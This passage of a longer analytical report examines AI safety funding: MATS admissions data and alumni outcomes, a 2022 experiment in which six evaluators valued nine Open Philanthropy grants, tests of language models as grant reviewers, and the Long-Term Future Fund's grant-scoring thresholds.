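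To justify hurrying, they also need the premise that faster automation is good. Keller accepts much of their determinism but complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that they support that premise with a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence. Without the premise, a person could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any profitable harm.

Claims about a particular company are easier to check. Before investing, a donor could record which other investors had made offers, how much they offered and what control they wanted. The donor's money was probably replaceable if the round had more willing buyers than shares, but it was only partly replaceable if the founders would otherwise have had to wait six months or accept an investor who wanted quick profits. When safety-minded investors turn a company down, donors could also track how soon it raises the money elsewhere. Dai's refusal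 did not stop Anthropic, but that is weak evidence about what would have happened if Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused too.

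## The MATS programme: choosing new researchers and counting where they go

AI companies need researchers as well as money, and AI safety funders help train those researchers. The best-known training programme is probably MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. Most of its fellows go on to work in AI safety, but some take jobs making AI systems more powerful, and people in the field disagree about how much that matters. MATS has also published data on its admissions, so outsiders can check how well the qualities it selects for predict people's later performance.

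### From five fellows to about a hundred

MATS began as a side project of students connected to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says the funder made its first grant to the project, of $250,000, in 2019. In the funder's published records, however, the first grants that name MATS date from November 2021 and total $195,000. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists another $1,008,127 for the second cohort.

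Each cohort now has about 100 fellows or slightly more, and in 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. The mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and non-profits.

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). In an online discussion, a critic denied that this showed fellows were getting better, worrying that a prestigious programme attracts people who have learned to look like good applicants, which would also lower the admission rate. Someone from MATS replied that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had risen consistently. But MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* found that mentors' average rating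 stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. Mentors may have come to expect more, which would hide an improvement.

### How MATS chooses

Until recently, mentors reviewed their own applicants, individually or in small groups. MATS centralised most of this reviewing for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants, which left 1,991. Language models then scored the rest, and 804 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers.

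MATS gives applicants for experimental work a combined score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical skills and 15% for soft skills. It multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. A physicist whose experience counts as distant would have a research score of 4 reduced to 2.4, while someone from an adjacent field with a score of 3 would get 2.55. Wentworth wants to recruit people with the technical depth of a physics postdoc, so a follower of his would probably object to this.

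Mentors also look for different things in applicants. In MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors working on interpretability gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on the control and oversight of AI systems preferred software engineering and soft skills. For mentors who test models for dangerous capabilities, better soft skills slightly lowered an applicant's chances. A single ranking of applicants is therefore a compromise between mentors' preferences.

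According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the application measured motivation by asking applicants to rank the risks from AI and scoring how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS (2026), an overview of all these analyses, calls this an effective screen that takes little effort. But experts disagree about which risks matter most, so the screen also selects people who already agree with whoever wrote the reference order. Among references, those from AI safety organisations improved an applicant's chances most, which also favours people the field already knows.

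Some mentors asked for a test of "research taste", the ability to tell promising research from unpromising. In the test, applicants assessed an imaginary research project. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of the 55 people with the top grade and 12% of the 50 with the bottom grade. Another 24 people had misused AI tools. Their scores averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so a high score could come from good taste or from using AI. Mentors ranked only three of the 24.

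### Whether the scores predicted later results

The combined score predicts fairly well whom mentors will choose. MATS measures this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random scores would give 0.5. The combined score gets 0.82 among all applicants for experimental work and 0.68 among those who reached the last stage. But mentors also judge from applications, so this mostly shows that the two sets of judges look for similar things.

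The score also misses some applicants whom mentors go on to rank. MATS advanced 14 applicants by a special route because of their coding results, and mentors ranked five of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. Another 14 people had failed the scoring stage but trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. About eight of them were ranked, mostly through his separate process.

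MATS has better evidence from the three previous cohorts, because mentors rated those fellows after working with them. The table combines MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which covers a commercial coding test, with its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which covers the whole application.

| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentor's later rating (correlation) | Variation in ratings that the application explains |
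|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were much more likely to get in, but their mentors later rated them no higher than other participants. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or relying on it less.

That may be too hasty, because MATS can only compare people it admitted. Suppose coding and judgement matter equally, and a programme marks each out of 10 and admits people whose marks add up to 12. It takes one person with 9 for coding and 3 for judgement, another with 6 and 6, and a third with 3 and 9. All three do equally well, so their coding marks don't predict how well they do, even though coding is half of what matters. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that MATS had been giving the test about the right weight. MATS would have stronger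 evidence against the test if it admitted a few randomly chosen applicants with poor coding scores and they did just as well as the others.

The same problem affects a comparison with an outside test. One group of mentors, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, gives applicants a five-hour research engineering task that MATS did not help design. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between scores on that task and MATS's combined score among 87 people. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.17 to +0.26. All 87 had already passed several stages of selection, so their combined scores differed little.

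The figures in the table's last column are probably too high, because MATS fitted its formula to 55 to 67 fellows per cohort and then tested it on the same people. Mentors' ratings are also a doubtful measure of good research. Mentors gave separate marks for subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation. Many mentors were also rating people they had picked themselves.

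Other measures agree only weakly with mentors' ratings. MATS has reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these scores had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and almost no correlation with later publications. If nobody knows which measure is right, an application that fails to predict one of them might still predict good research.

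Later publications are easier to predict. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78, though the samples were again small and these figures are probably too high. In the two most recent cohorts studied, the best predictor was, unsurprisingly, the applicant's earlier publication record. These results don't show whether the papers make AI safer.

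Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied a similar problem in medicine, with far more people, in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (2025). They had data on 4,659 alumni of American programmes that train doctors to do research, and more detailed records for 593 graduates of two of them. They found that grades, test scores and other applicant metrics predicted neither performance in training nor later research effort. Those programmes could also observe only the people they had admitted, so the scores may still help to rule out weak applicants.

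MATS likewise thinks it can use applications to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. It makes offers to only about 6% of applicants, so most of its close decisions fall in that top fifth. A funder should therefore be slow to treat a rejection from MATS as evidence that a person can't do good research.

### Where the alumni went

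In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% said they were working or interning on "alignment/control", and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

MATS first published that last figure as 7%. It then removed two people who had not finished the programme in time to count and two who had replied too late. The correction seems reasonable, but it shows how much the result depends on a few people. About 85 alumni did not reply. If a tenth of them worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

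Respondents chose their own categories, so the figures depend partly on how they saw their jobs. Those on safety teams at the leading AI companies generally chose "alignment/control", and some also chose capabilities.

A second survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that its most engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. In the accompanying table, 94% of the latest cohort's respondents have ties to an AI safety organisation and 100% to a leading AI company. The categories evidently overlap, so the table can't show how many people at the companies do safety work and how many do other work.

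MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. It says around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

A job title shows that an employer thought the person worth hiring, but not whether the research is any good, whether the employer uses it, or whether the person would have ended up there without MATS. When asked in the 2025 survey how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better résumé may only help an alumnus win a job that another capable applicant would have taken.

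MATS's staff have said that much of its benefit comes from helping people enter AI safety sooner than they otherwise would have. If a fellow starts useful work a year earlier because of MATS, the programme should get credit for one year of work, not a whole career. In 2024, 78% of respondents thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. This may overstate the programme's effect, since the figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and people who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit. One respondent said they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that going into it was a good thing.

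### The 2026 argument about recruiting

In March 2026 Asya Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS and similar programmes, published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. "Capacity-building" means increasing the number of capable people working on a problem. Bergal argued that many people about to join AI safety organisations would do more good by starting or joining programmes that recruit others, because persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem roughly doubles your own contribution.

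Bergal's main evidence that recruiting works was a 2023 survey of 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, important work on catastrophic risks. When asked to name the four greatest influences on their careers, 60% included a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%. Only six people (2%) named MATS, but the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was tiny. Bergal pointed out that the team had found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and that respondents knew who was asking.

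The survey is reasonable evidence that such programmes change careers, but it doesn't show that the changes do good, because a programme can also help people do more harmful work. Bergal acknowledged that recruiting can misrepresent important ideas, put off potential allies and give power to people who make things worse, but judged the overall record very positive.

One commenter asked how many MATS recruits went on to speed up AI development. Another replied with a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which the second commenter considered much better. But this assumes that the ratio is what matters. If each extra capabilities researcher brings dangerous AI a little closer, the 500 new ones do harm however many safety researchers there are, and the 500 new safety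 researchers have to do enough good to offset it.

Someone from MATS estimated that one new median safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 new median capabilities researchers, and said that 10 "isn't crazy". MATS had earlier guessed 5 to 10, reasoning that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation and safety has more easy gains left. The same person reported that MATS's career records show eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. If MATS's figure of 80% in safety comes from the same records, about 10% of its alumni work on capabilities, far more than the one respondent in 72 from 2024.

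A critic thought the count misclassified some people. Making current models reliable can help companies build and sell stronger ones without bringing anyone closer to controlling a system much more capable than people, so the critic wanted to count researchers who do this as contributing to capabilities, even if their job title is "alignment researcher". This is close to the objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the critic said they no longer believed its most extreme version. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone hoped that recent recruiting would bring few new employees to the AI companies and called that "a plus not a minus". MATS would probably count a job on one of those companies' safety teams as a success.

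Another critic thought earlier efforts to build up the field had probably been strongly harmful so far, if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts, loosely, as one of their results. Habryka answered that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a public record of having worried about the problem for a long time. He thought the overall effect might well be negative, but that this wasn't obvious. He also expected that he could tell good programmes from bad ones in advance, mainly by whether they move people into jobs that reward building powerful AI or jobs that reward helping others understand it.

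Someone who agreed with Habryka doubted that slower AI development would have provided much useful time, since the world would have faced the same risks with less warning. They also expected any future speed-up from recruiting to be much smaller, because so many other people and so much other money have come into AI.

### What eight to one can settle

Let $v$ be the average good that an alumnus in a safety role does because of MATS, and $h$ the average harm that an alumnus in a capabilities role does because of it. For every nine alumni, eight in safety and one in capabilities, the total is

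$$T = 8v - h$$

This total is negative only if $v$ is less than $h/8$, meaning that an average safety hire does less than one eighth as much good as an average capabilities hire does harm. On the lower guess from MATS, $v = 10h$ and the total is $+79h$. On the higher guess it is $+799h$. Even if the true ratio were four safety hires to one capabilities hire, the lower guess would give $+39h$ for every five alumni.

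The critics can accept the count and still reject the conclusion, because they disagree about $v$. Suppose the average safety role does slight harm, with $v = -0.1h$. A ratio of eight to one then gives a total of $-1.8h$. The 2024 survey's ratio without the independent researchers, 35 to 1, gives $-4.5h$, which is worse because the additional safety roles also do harm.

Most critics would expect some of the "safety" roles to do harm and the rest to do good. If each harmful role does as much harm as a capabilities job, and each good role does an equal amount of good, the total turns negative once more than 44% of the safety roles are harmful. If each good role does ten times that much good, about 90% would have to be harmful. So a person can believe that a third of MATS's safety placements speed up AI and still support the programme.

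The estimate from MATS was about the median researcher, but the total depends on the average, which a few people can dominate. If 800 alumni worked in safety and 100 in capabilities, with $v = 10h$, the total would be $+7{,}900h$. One alumnus who founded an AI company and did $8{,}000h$ of harm would cancel all of it. That person would be one of 900 entries in a table of job titles, as would an alumnus whose safety organisation prevented a disaster.

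A funder could learn more by reading the work of a random sample of, say, 30 alumni. People who disagree about the AI companies could each judge whether that work did good or harm, without seeing the alumni's job titles. They might still disagree, but about particular pieces of research.

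## An experiment in which six evaluators valued the same nine grants

In 2022, six people who knew the AI safety field each estimated how much good nine grants had done, discussed them for an hour, and then estimated again. The grants were about four years old, so the evaluators could look at what the money had paid for, unlike a grantmaker reading a new proposal. Even so, most evaluators contradicted their own earlier answers.

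Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) organised the exercise and describes it in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). He wanted a quick way to put numbers on projects, and he asked the evaluators for ratios between the grants' values. An evaluator who has no idea by how many percentage points a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe may still be willing to say that it did ten times as much good as another grant.

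### A first attempt with research papers

Earlier that year, for *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere had six researchers from the effective altruism movement compare 15 pieces of research in pairs. The pieces ranged from a comment on an internet forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. The researchers ranked them in roughly the same order but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse valued the top piece at about $10^5$ times the bottom one, while Gavin Leech put the ratio between his top and bottom pieces at more than $10^{12}$. The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers along a chain of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin answered 33 when comparing the two directly.

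Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the answers and was more impressed by how well the six researchers agreed. Their agreement on a logarithmic scale was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. That is far above the usual figures for single reviewers of grant applications, but the researchers had an easier task, since almost anyone would rank Shannon's work above a forum comment. Erosheva and colleagues found with medical proposals that a wide range of quality raises such coefficients. Grantmakers mostly choose between applications that are much closer in quality.

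Moss also estimated how noisy each person's comparisons were. For five of the six, a single answer was typically off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Moss advised participants not to aim for consistency, because some errors cancel when people judge each comparison afresh instead of working it out from earlier answers, which repeats old errors.

### The nine grants

Four of the six researchers from the first experiment returned for the second: Leech, Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch. Daniel Filan and an anonymous evaluator joined them. Sempere had picked friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about Open Philanthropy's grants. The nine grants were all those over $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce the risk from AI.

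Sempere asked participants to judge each grant's counterfactual impact with hindsight, so a good project that would have found the money elsewhere could get a low value. Participants answered with ranges. An answer of "1 to 10" meant they were 90% confident that the true ratio was between those numbers.

The evaluators made their first estimates in two ways. In an app, they compared two grants at a time and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app sorted the grants along the way, so nobody had to compare all 36 pairs. They then filled in a tree, which one participant called painful. They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, such as governance work, and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. Another participant guessed that such a year reduced the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.03%.

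After seeing their two sets of answers side by side, participants gave a best guess. About a month later they discussed each grant and guessed again, this time dividing roughly 100 units of value among the nine. The process took each person two to three hours.

Open Philanthropy estimated the cost of the scholarships in the table at $159,000 and the cost of the fellowship at $1,245,000, somewhat more than the figure Sempere used for the fellowship. The last column shows how many participants, out of five, had no overlap between their two initial ranges for a grant. The sixth participant used only the app.

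| Grant | Size | Ranges that did not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford University, research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 | 2 of 5 |
| Scholarships for two researchers | $159,000 | 2 of 5 |
| MIRI, retraining programme | $150,000 | 2 of 5 |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | 2 of 5 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, seven PhD students | $1,245,000 | 1 of 5 |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 | 3 of 5 |
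| Stanford University, machine learning security | $100,000 | 4 of 5 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | 2 of 5 |
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | 1 of 5 |

### Two answers from the same person

In 19 of the 45 cases, a participant's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, which greatly surprised Sempere. This happened for six of the nine grants with one participant and for only one grant with another.

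When two ranges do not overlap, at least one must be wrong. So at least 19 of the 90 ranges, or 21%, missed the true value. If participants had judged their own uncertainty well, about 10% would have missed. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten. He also said he may not have made clear whether participants should estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value. Estimating the expected value would justify a narrower range.

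Sevilla's answers to the app contradicted each other. He thought the fellowship had been 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as the grant to Ought, and the Oxford grant 20 to 50 times as valuable as the fellowship. Those answers imply that the Oxford grant was 2,000 to 50,000 times as valuable as Ought's, but when he compared the two directly, he answered 100 to 1,000. Each answer may have seemed reasonable on its own, but small errors compound when ratios are multiplied together.

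Some of the contradictions would hardly matter to a funder. The Stanford grant had the most contradictions, but at least one participant, Sevilla, thought it had produced nothing substantial. If one method values a grant at 0.001 to 0.01 units and the other at 0.1 to 1, the ratio between the estimates is large, but the grant did very little by either estimate. Contradictions about the Oxford grant are more worrying, because some participants thought it had done most of the good achieved by the nine grants.

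One participant's first best guess gave the Oxford grant 71% of the value of all nine, the scholarships 21.2%, and the other seven less than 8% combined. Several other participants also put most of the value in a single grant and considered some of the rest nearly worthless, as hits-based funders would expect. The first participant valued the Oxford grant 3.3 times as highly as the scholarships, but it cost 2.7 times as much. Per $100,000, the Oxford grant was worth 16.5 units and the scholarships 13.3, a gap far smaller than the contradictions in the first round. Sempere had asked for the value of whole grants because anyone can divide by the cost afterwards, and a funder choosing what to fund next would need to do so.

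### What an hour's discussion did

After the discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped. For one grant, the narrowest of the six ranges ran from 48 to 90, the widest from 0.1 to 1,000, and another from −16 to 54. All six included the values from 48 to 54.

But overlapping ranges are weak evidence of agreement, because a range as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any other. The evaluator who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm, while the one who answered 48 to 90 saw almost no chance of that, and a funder would want to know why they disagreed.

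Sempere took the convergence as weak evidence that the estimates were accurate. He cited Aumann's agreement theorem, under which rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. If the participants were sharing facts and reasoning well, their estimates should have moved closer together. Sempere acknowledged that this should also have happened if participants wanted to avoid looking foolish or deferred to whoever sounded most confident. He added that deference could help if the group correctly identified who knew most about each grant.

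One participant missed the discussion and only read the notes, and apparently gave the range of 48 to 90. This is weak evidence that the arguments could persuade someone who felt no pressure in the room, but it is only one person, and notes can also reveal what everyone else thinks.

British grant review shows a similar pattern. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, analysed 2,267 applications to two research councils. Individual reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with one another. The figure was 0.38 for funding panel members, who could read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, although they scored only applications that had survived the first cut. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members may use the scale more consistently. Having read the same opinions would also bring their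 scores closer together, whether or not those opinions were right.

Sempere gave his participants a briefing on the grants that included some of his own opinions. Some complained and said they had mainly used the links to sources, while others found the opinions useful. Sempere was not very worried, because forecasters also start from a base rate and nobody minds that if the result is accurate. A commenter replied that of course Sempere thought the starting point was accurate, since the opinions were his own. If he repeated the experiment, Sempere would first give participants only facts, then show them opinions after they had made their own estimates.

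The guesses before and after the discussion are also hard to compare, because the first set were accidentally means and the second medians. These differ a lot for very uncertain quantities. On the software's usual assumptions, a range of 1 to 100 has a median of 10 and a mean of about 27, so a participant could appear to have changed their mind when they hadn't.

A second group could help show whether the evaluators' agreement came from shared knowledge or social pressure. Sempere suggested asking other people with good judgement to value the same grants without contact with the first group. If they reached similar figures from the facts alone, social pressure would be a less likely explanation. Both groups might still share a mistaken view of what reduces the risk from AI, and there is no outside measure of the grants' true value to check them against.

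### When an estimate can be negative

Participants also disagreed about how much harm some grants could have done, and this made part of the analysis fail. Sempere had combined estimates using the geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ numbers together and takes the $n$th root. It suits positive estimates that differ by large factors. If one evaluator values a grant at 1 and another at 100, the ordinary average is 50.5, which barely reflects the first estimate. The geometric mean is 10, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one.

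With negative numbers, the results stop making sense:

| Evaluators' estimates | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| +8 and −2 | None, since −16 has no real square root | +3 |
| −4 and −9 | +6 | −6.5 |
| +100, +10 and −1 | −10 | +36.3 |
| +50 and 0 | 0 | +25 |

In the second row, both evaluators think the grant did harm, but their combined estimate is that it did good. In the third, two favourable estimates and one mildly unfavourable one combine into an estimate of large harm. Moss's method can't handle negative estimates either, because it uses logarithms, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

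Sempere had not considered that estimates could be negative, and reported that this "wrought havoc" with the app's combined ranges. Someone who checked the tables from after the discussion also found that the combined range for the fellowship went down to −73, although no participant had gone below −2.4, and that one participant's range of 250 to 320 did not contain their own central guess of 35.

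The ordinary mean at least gives a usable number in every row, though it hides any disagreement about whether a grant did harm. One remedy is to keep both views and weight them equally. The average in the first row is still +3, but the record also contains a 50% chance that the grant did harm, which a cautious funder can act on.

Ratios can hide disagreement about whether a grant helps or harms. Suppose one evaluator values two grants at +6 and +3, and another values them at −6 and −3. Both will report that the first grant is "twice as valuable" as the second, even though one would most want to fund it and the other would most want to stop it. QURI later accepted that a single ratio works poorly when either value may be negative or zero, and proposed storing a linked pair of estimates to preserve the signs. It also sees an advantage in ratios, because people who disagree about whether a whole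 field does harm can still agree about how its projects compare. That helps a funder who has already decided to support the field, but not one who is still deciding whether to support it.

### What the participants thought of it

The participants were fairly critical of the exercise. One called the results "clearly mediocre" and the estimates wildly inconsistent, but thought they were a good starting point for better work. This participant thought most of the group had never had to estimate the relative value of such projects, and wanted evaluators to have far more data. For a grant that had paid ten people, for instance, the participant wanted a list of everything those people had produced, with comments from others in the area.

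Another participant was left sceptical of pairwise comparison. Their own combined estimates had greatly surprised them, and they thought people later converged by using common sense to move points from one grant to another. If so, the comparisons contributed little to the final agreement. A commenter told Sempere they would have asked for single numbers instead of ranges, because it was unclear what the ranges meant. For example, someone who thinks a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless could multiply their whole range by 0.2, or widen it to include values near zero. Sempere still preferred ranges because they can reveal disagreements that single numbers hide.

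The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere calculated that evaluating every grant in effective altruism this way would take the work of half to two full-time staff. He recommended the method for rapid evaluations. For important decisions, he recommended a slower method in which the evaluator estimates each step in a project's theory of change.

He tried this on the Oxford group, by then known as GovAI. He put the chance of human-level general AI before 2030 at 12%, the chance that it would be built in Britain at 30%, and the chance that DeepMind would be the builder at 90%. He guessed that GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. The reduction in risk is then

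$$0.12 \times 0.30 \times 0.90 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0016$$

or 0.16 percentage points. Sempere reported half that, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. Anyone can find such a slip when the steps are on the page, which is a real advantage over a bare statement that one grant was worth fifty of another. The steps can still be the wrong ones. A commenter thought the estimate too optimistic and objected that it left out GovAI's main benefit, which was bringing people into the field. Sempere conceded that the five-point improvement was a crude guess and could be less than half a point.

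### AI models as evaluators

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI safety grants with a different group. Sempere (2023) tried relative values on animal charities and called the estimates "admittedly mediocre". QURI suggested that language models might write such valuations, and other researchers have since tested models on ordinary grant applications.

Thelwall and colleagues had six models score the British applications. The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, not far below the reviewers' 0.24 with one another, and at 0.14 with those of panel members. The models saw only two sections of each application, and all were small enough to run offline on a secure system, so much stronger current models might do better. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports an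 earlier test of the same model on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. The model matched the experts better when it read only titles and summaries (0.33) than when it read the full text (0.24), though the sample was small.

An AI evaluator could be useful in an experiment like Sempere's because a researcher can start it afresh for every comparison, so the other evaluators can't sway it. But repeated runs of one model are not independent judgments, and a model trained on the field's public arguments may repeat whichever view appears most often. Both studies also measured success by agreement with human reviewers, so a model could score perfectly while repeating all the reviewers' mistakes.

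A larger project called Deep Funding combines AI models with human comparisons to divide money among the software projects that Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, depends on. It aimed to set weights for about 30 main projects and 5,000 others beneath them, according to kronosapiens (2025). Competing models propose the weights, and human jurors compare some projects in pairs. *Deep Funding*, a post about the design, explains that the models closest to the jurors' scores then set the weights for all the projects. In the first phase, 45 jurors made about 650 comparisons in nine months.

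In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez objects that nobody can check how good the final weights are. The jury is the closest thing to a standard, but it may be becoming less independent. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of the jurors' software, describes an AI model that the software's developer later built to help them vote. If jurors follow the AI's suggestions, the winning model may be the one that best predicts those suggestions.

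## The Long-Term Future Fund: small grants decided by a few judges

From 2017 to August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund backed smaller and newer projects than most institutional funders do, many of them in AI safety. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, its parent organisation. A typical grant paid one person's salary for a few months. The fund has since closed. It published an unusual amount about how it made decisions, and outsiders checked some of the results.

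The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had little time for each decision. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, from August 2023, reports that the fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and made 263 grants, which averaged $34,600. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a fund manager estimated that the fund's staff was equivalent to about one and a half full-time people. If a full-time person works 2,000 hours a year, that is roughly three and a half hours per application. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's programme officer had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research alone.

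### One investigator and a few scores

The fund assigned each application to one manager, who looked into its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold. That threshold had varied between 2.0 and 2.5, and was 2.9 in August 2023.

Two or three people usually rated an application, or more if it was large, risky or close to the threshold. But another manager told people questioning Zhang that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of grants, and the chair then did a quick sanity check. The two accounts are compatible if the chair's check counted as a rating.

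The fund's managers used to discuss applications more. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) described its method as a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion. Asya Bergal recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that when she joined in 2020, the fund had five managers and received about 50 applications in each of its three yearly rounds. By early 2023, when she was chair, it was receiving 90 a month. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Less discussion makes the scores more independent, but it also means that a manager who would have a good objection may never see the application.

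The scale works against projects that divide opinion. If three managers score a project 5, 1 and 1, the average is 2.3, and it misses a threshold of 2.5. A project that all three score 3 gets through. The enthusiast may believe the first project could do as much good as a hundred ordinary grants, but can't give it more than 5. Open Philanthropy's committee averaged sums of money, so an enthusiast there had more influence on the result. The Long-Term Future Fund probably lost fewer such projects than the arithmetic suggests, because so few people scored each one. But a project then had to be lucky enough to get the enthusiast as its investigator.

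Managers seldom calculated expected value explicitly. One guessed in 2023 that they wrote out such an estimate for 5–20% of grants. Another had made estimates for whole classes of grant, such as independent researchers or websites, and mostly applied rules of thumb to individual cases. A third compared each application with an imaginary grant that was only just worth making. If that grant costs $30,000 and an applicant wants $90,000, the manager asks whether three of the imaginary grants would do more good. Six evaluators in the 2022 valuation experiment had trouble keeping similar ratios consistent, but this manager's task is easier because the imaginary grant stays the same and the manager only needs to judge which option is better.

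Zhang listed some of the managers' disagreements. Some gave more weight than others to the danger when an applicant showed both great promise and worrying signs. A research project could look world-saving to one manager and useless to another. When nobody at the fund found an idea convincing but people with good records endorsed it, managers differed on how far to trust them. They also disagreed about pay. The fund usually offered 70% of what a person could earn elsewhere, which for a graduate student in machine learning could be far above a normal academic stipend. Another manager saw more disagreement over policy work, outreach and forecasting, because their path to any benefit is less direct than that of technical research.

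Lack of time also favoured people the managers already knew. One manager said that an applicant's plan had seemed good, but that there hadn't been time to assess the applicant. The manager thought this was probably why so many grants went to people the team had met before.

### What the threshold meant

To show donors what their money would fund, Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score. They worked out how far down the list the fund could go with each budget, picked applications at random from each resulting band, and combined them into fictional examples.

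| Money for six months | Threshold | An example that only this budget would reach |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to spend a year looking for new ways that advanced models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher |
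| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a PhD whose earlier grant produced little to move into agent foundations |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers don't think matters much |

The fund's threshold for making a grant depended on donations as much as on its view of what counts as good work. When money became scarce at the end of 2022, the fund raised the threshold, and by the new standard it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 it also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had passed the threshold. The fund might have approved an application in August 2022 that it rejected a year later, so a rejection is weak evidence about the applicant unless you know its date.

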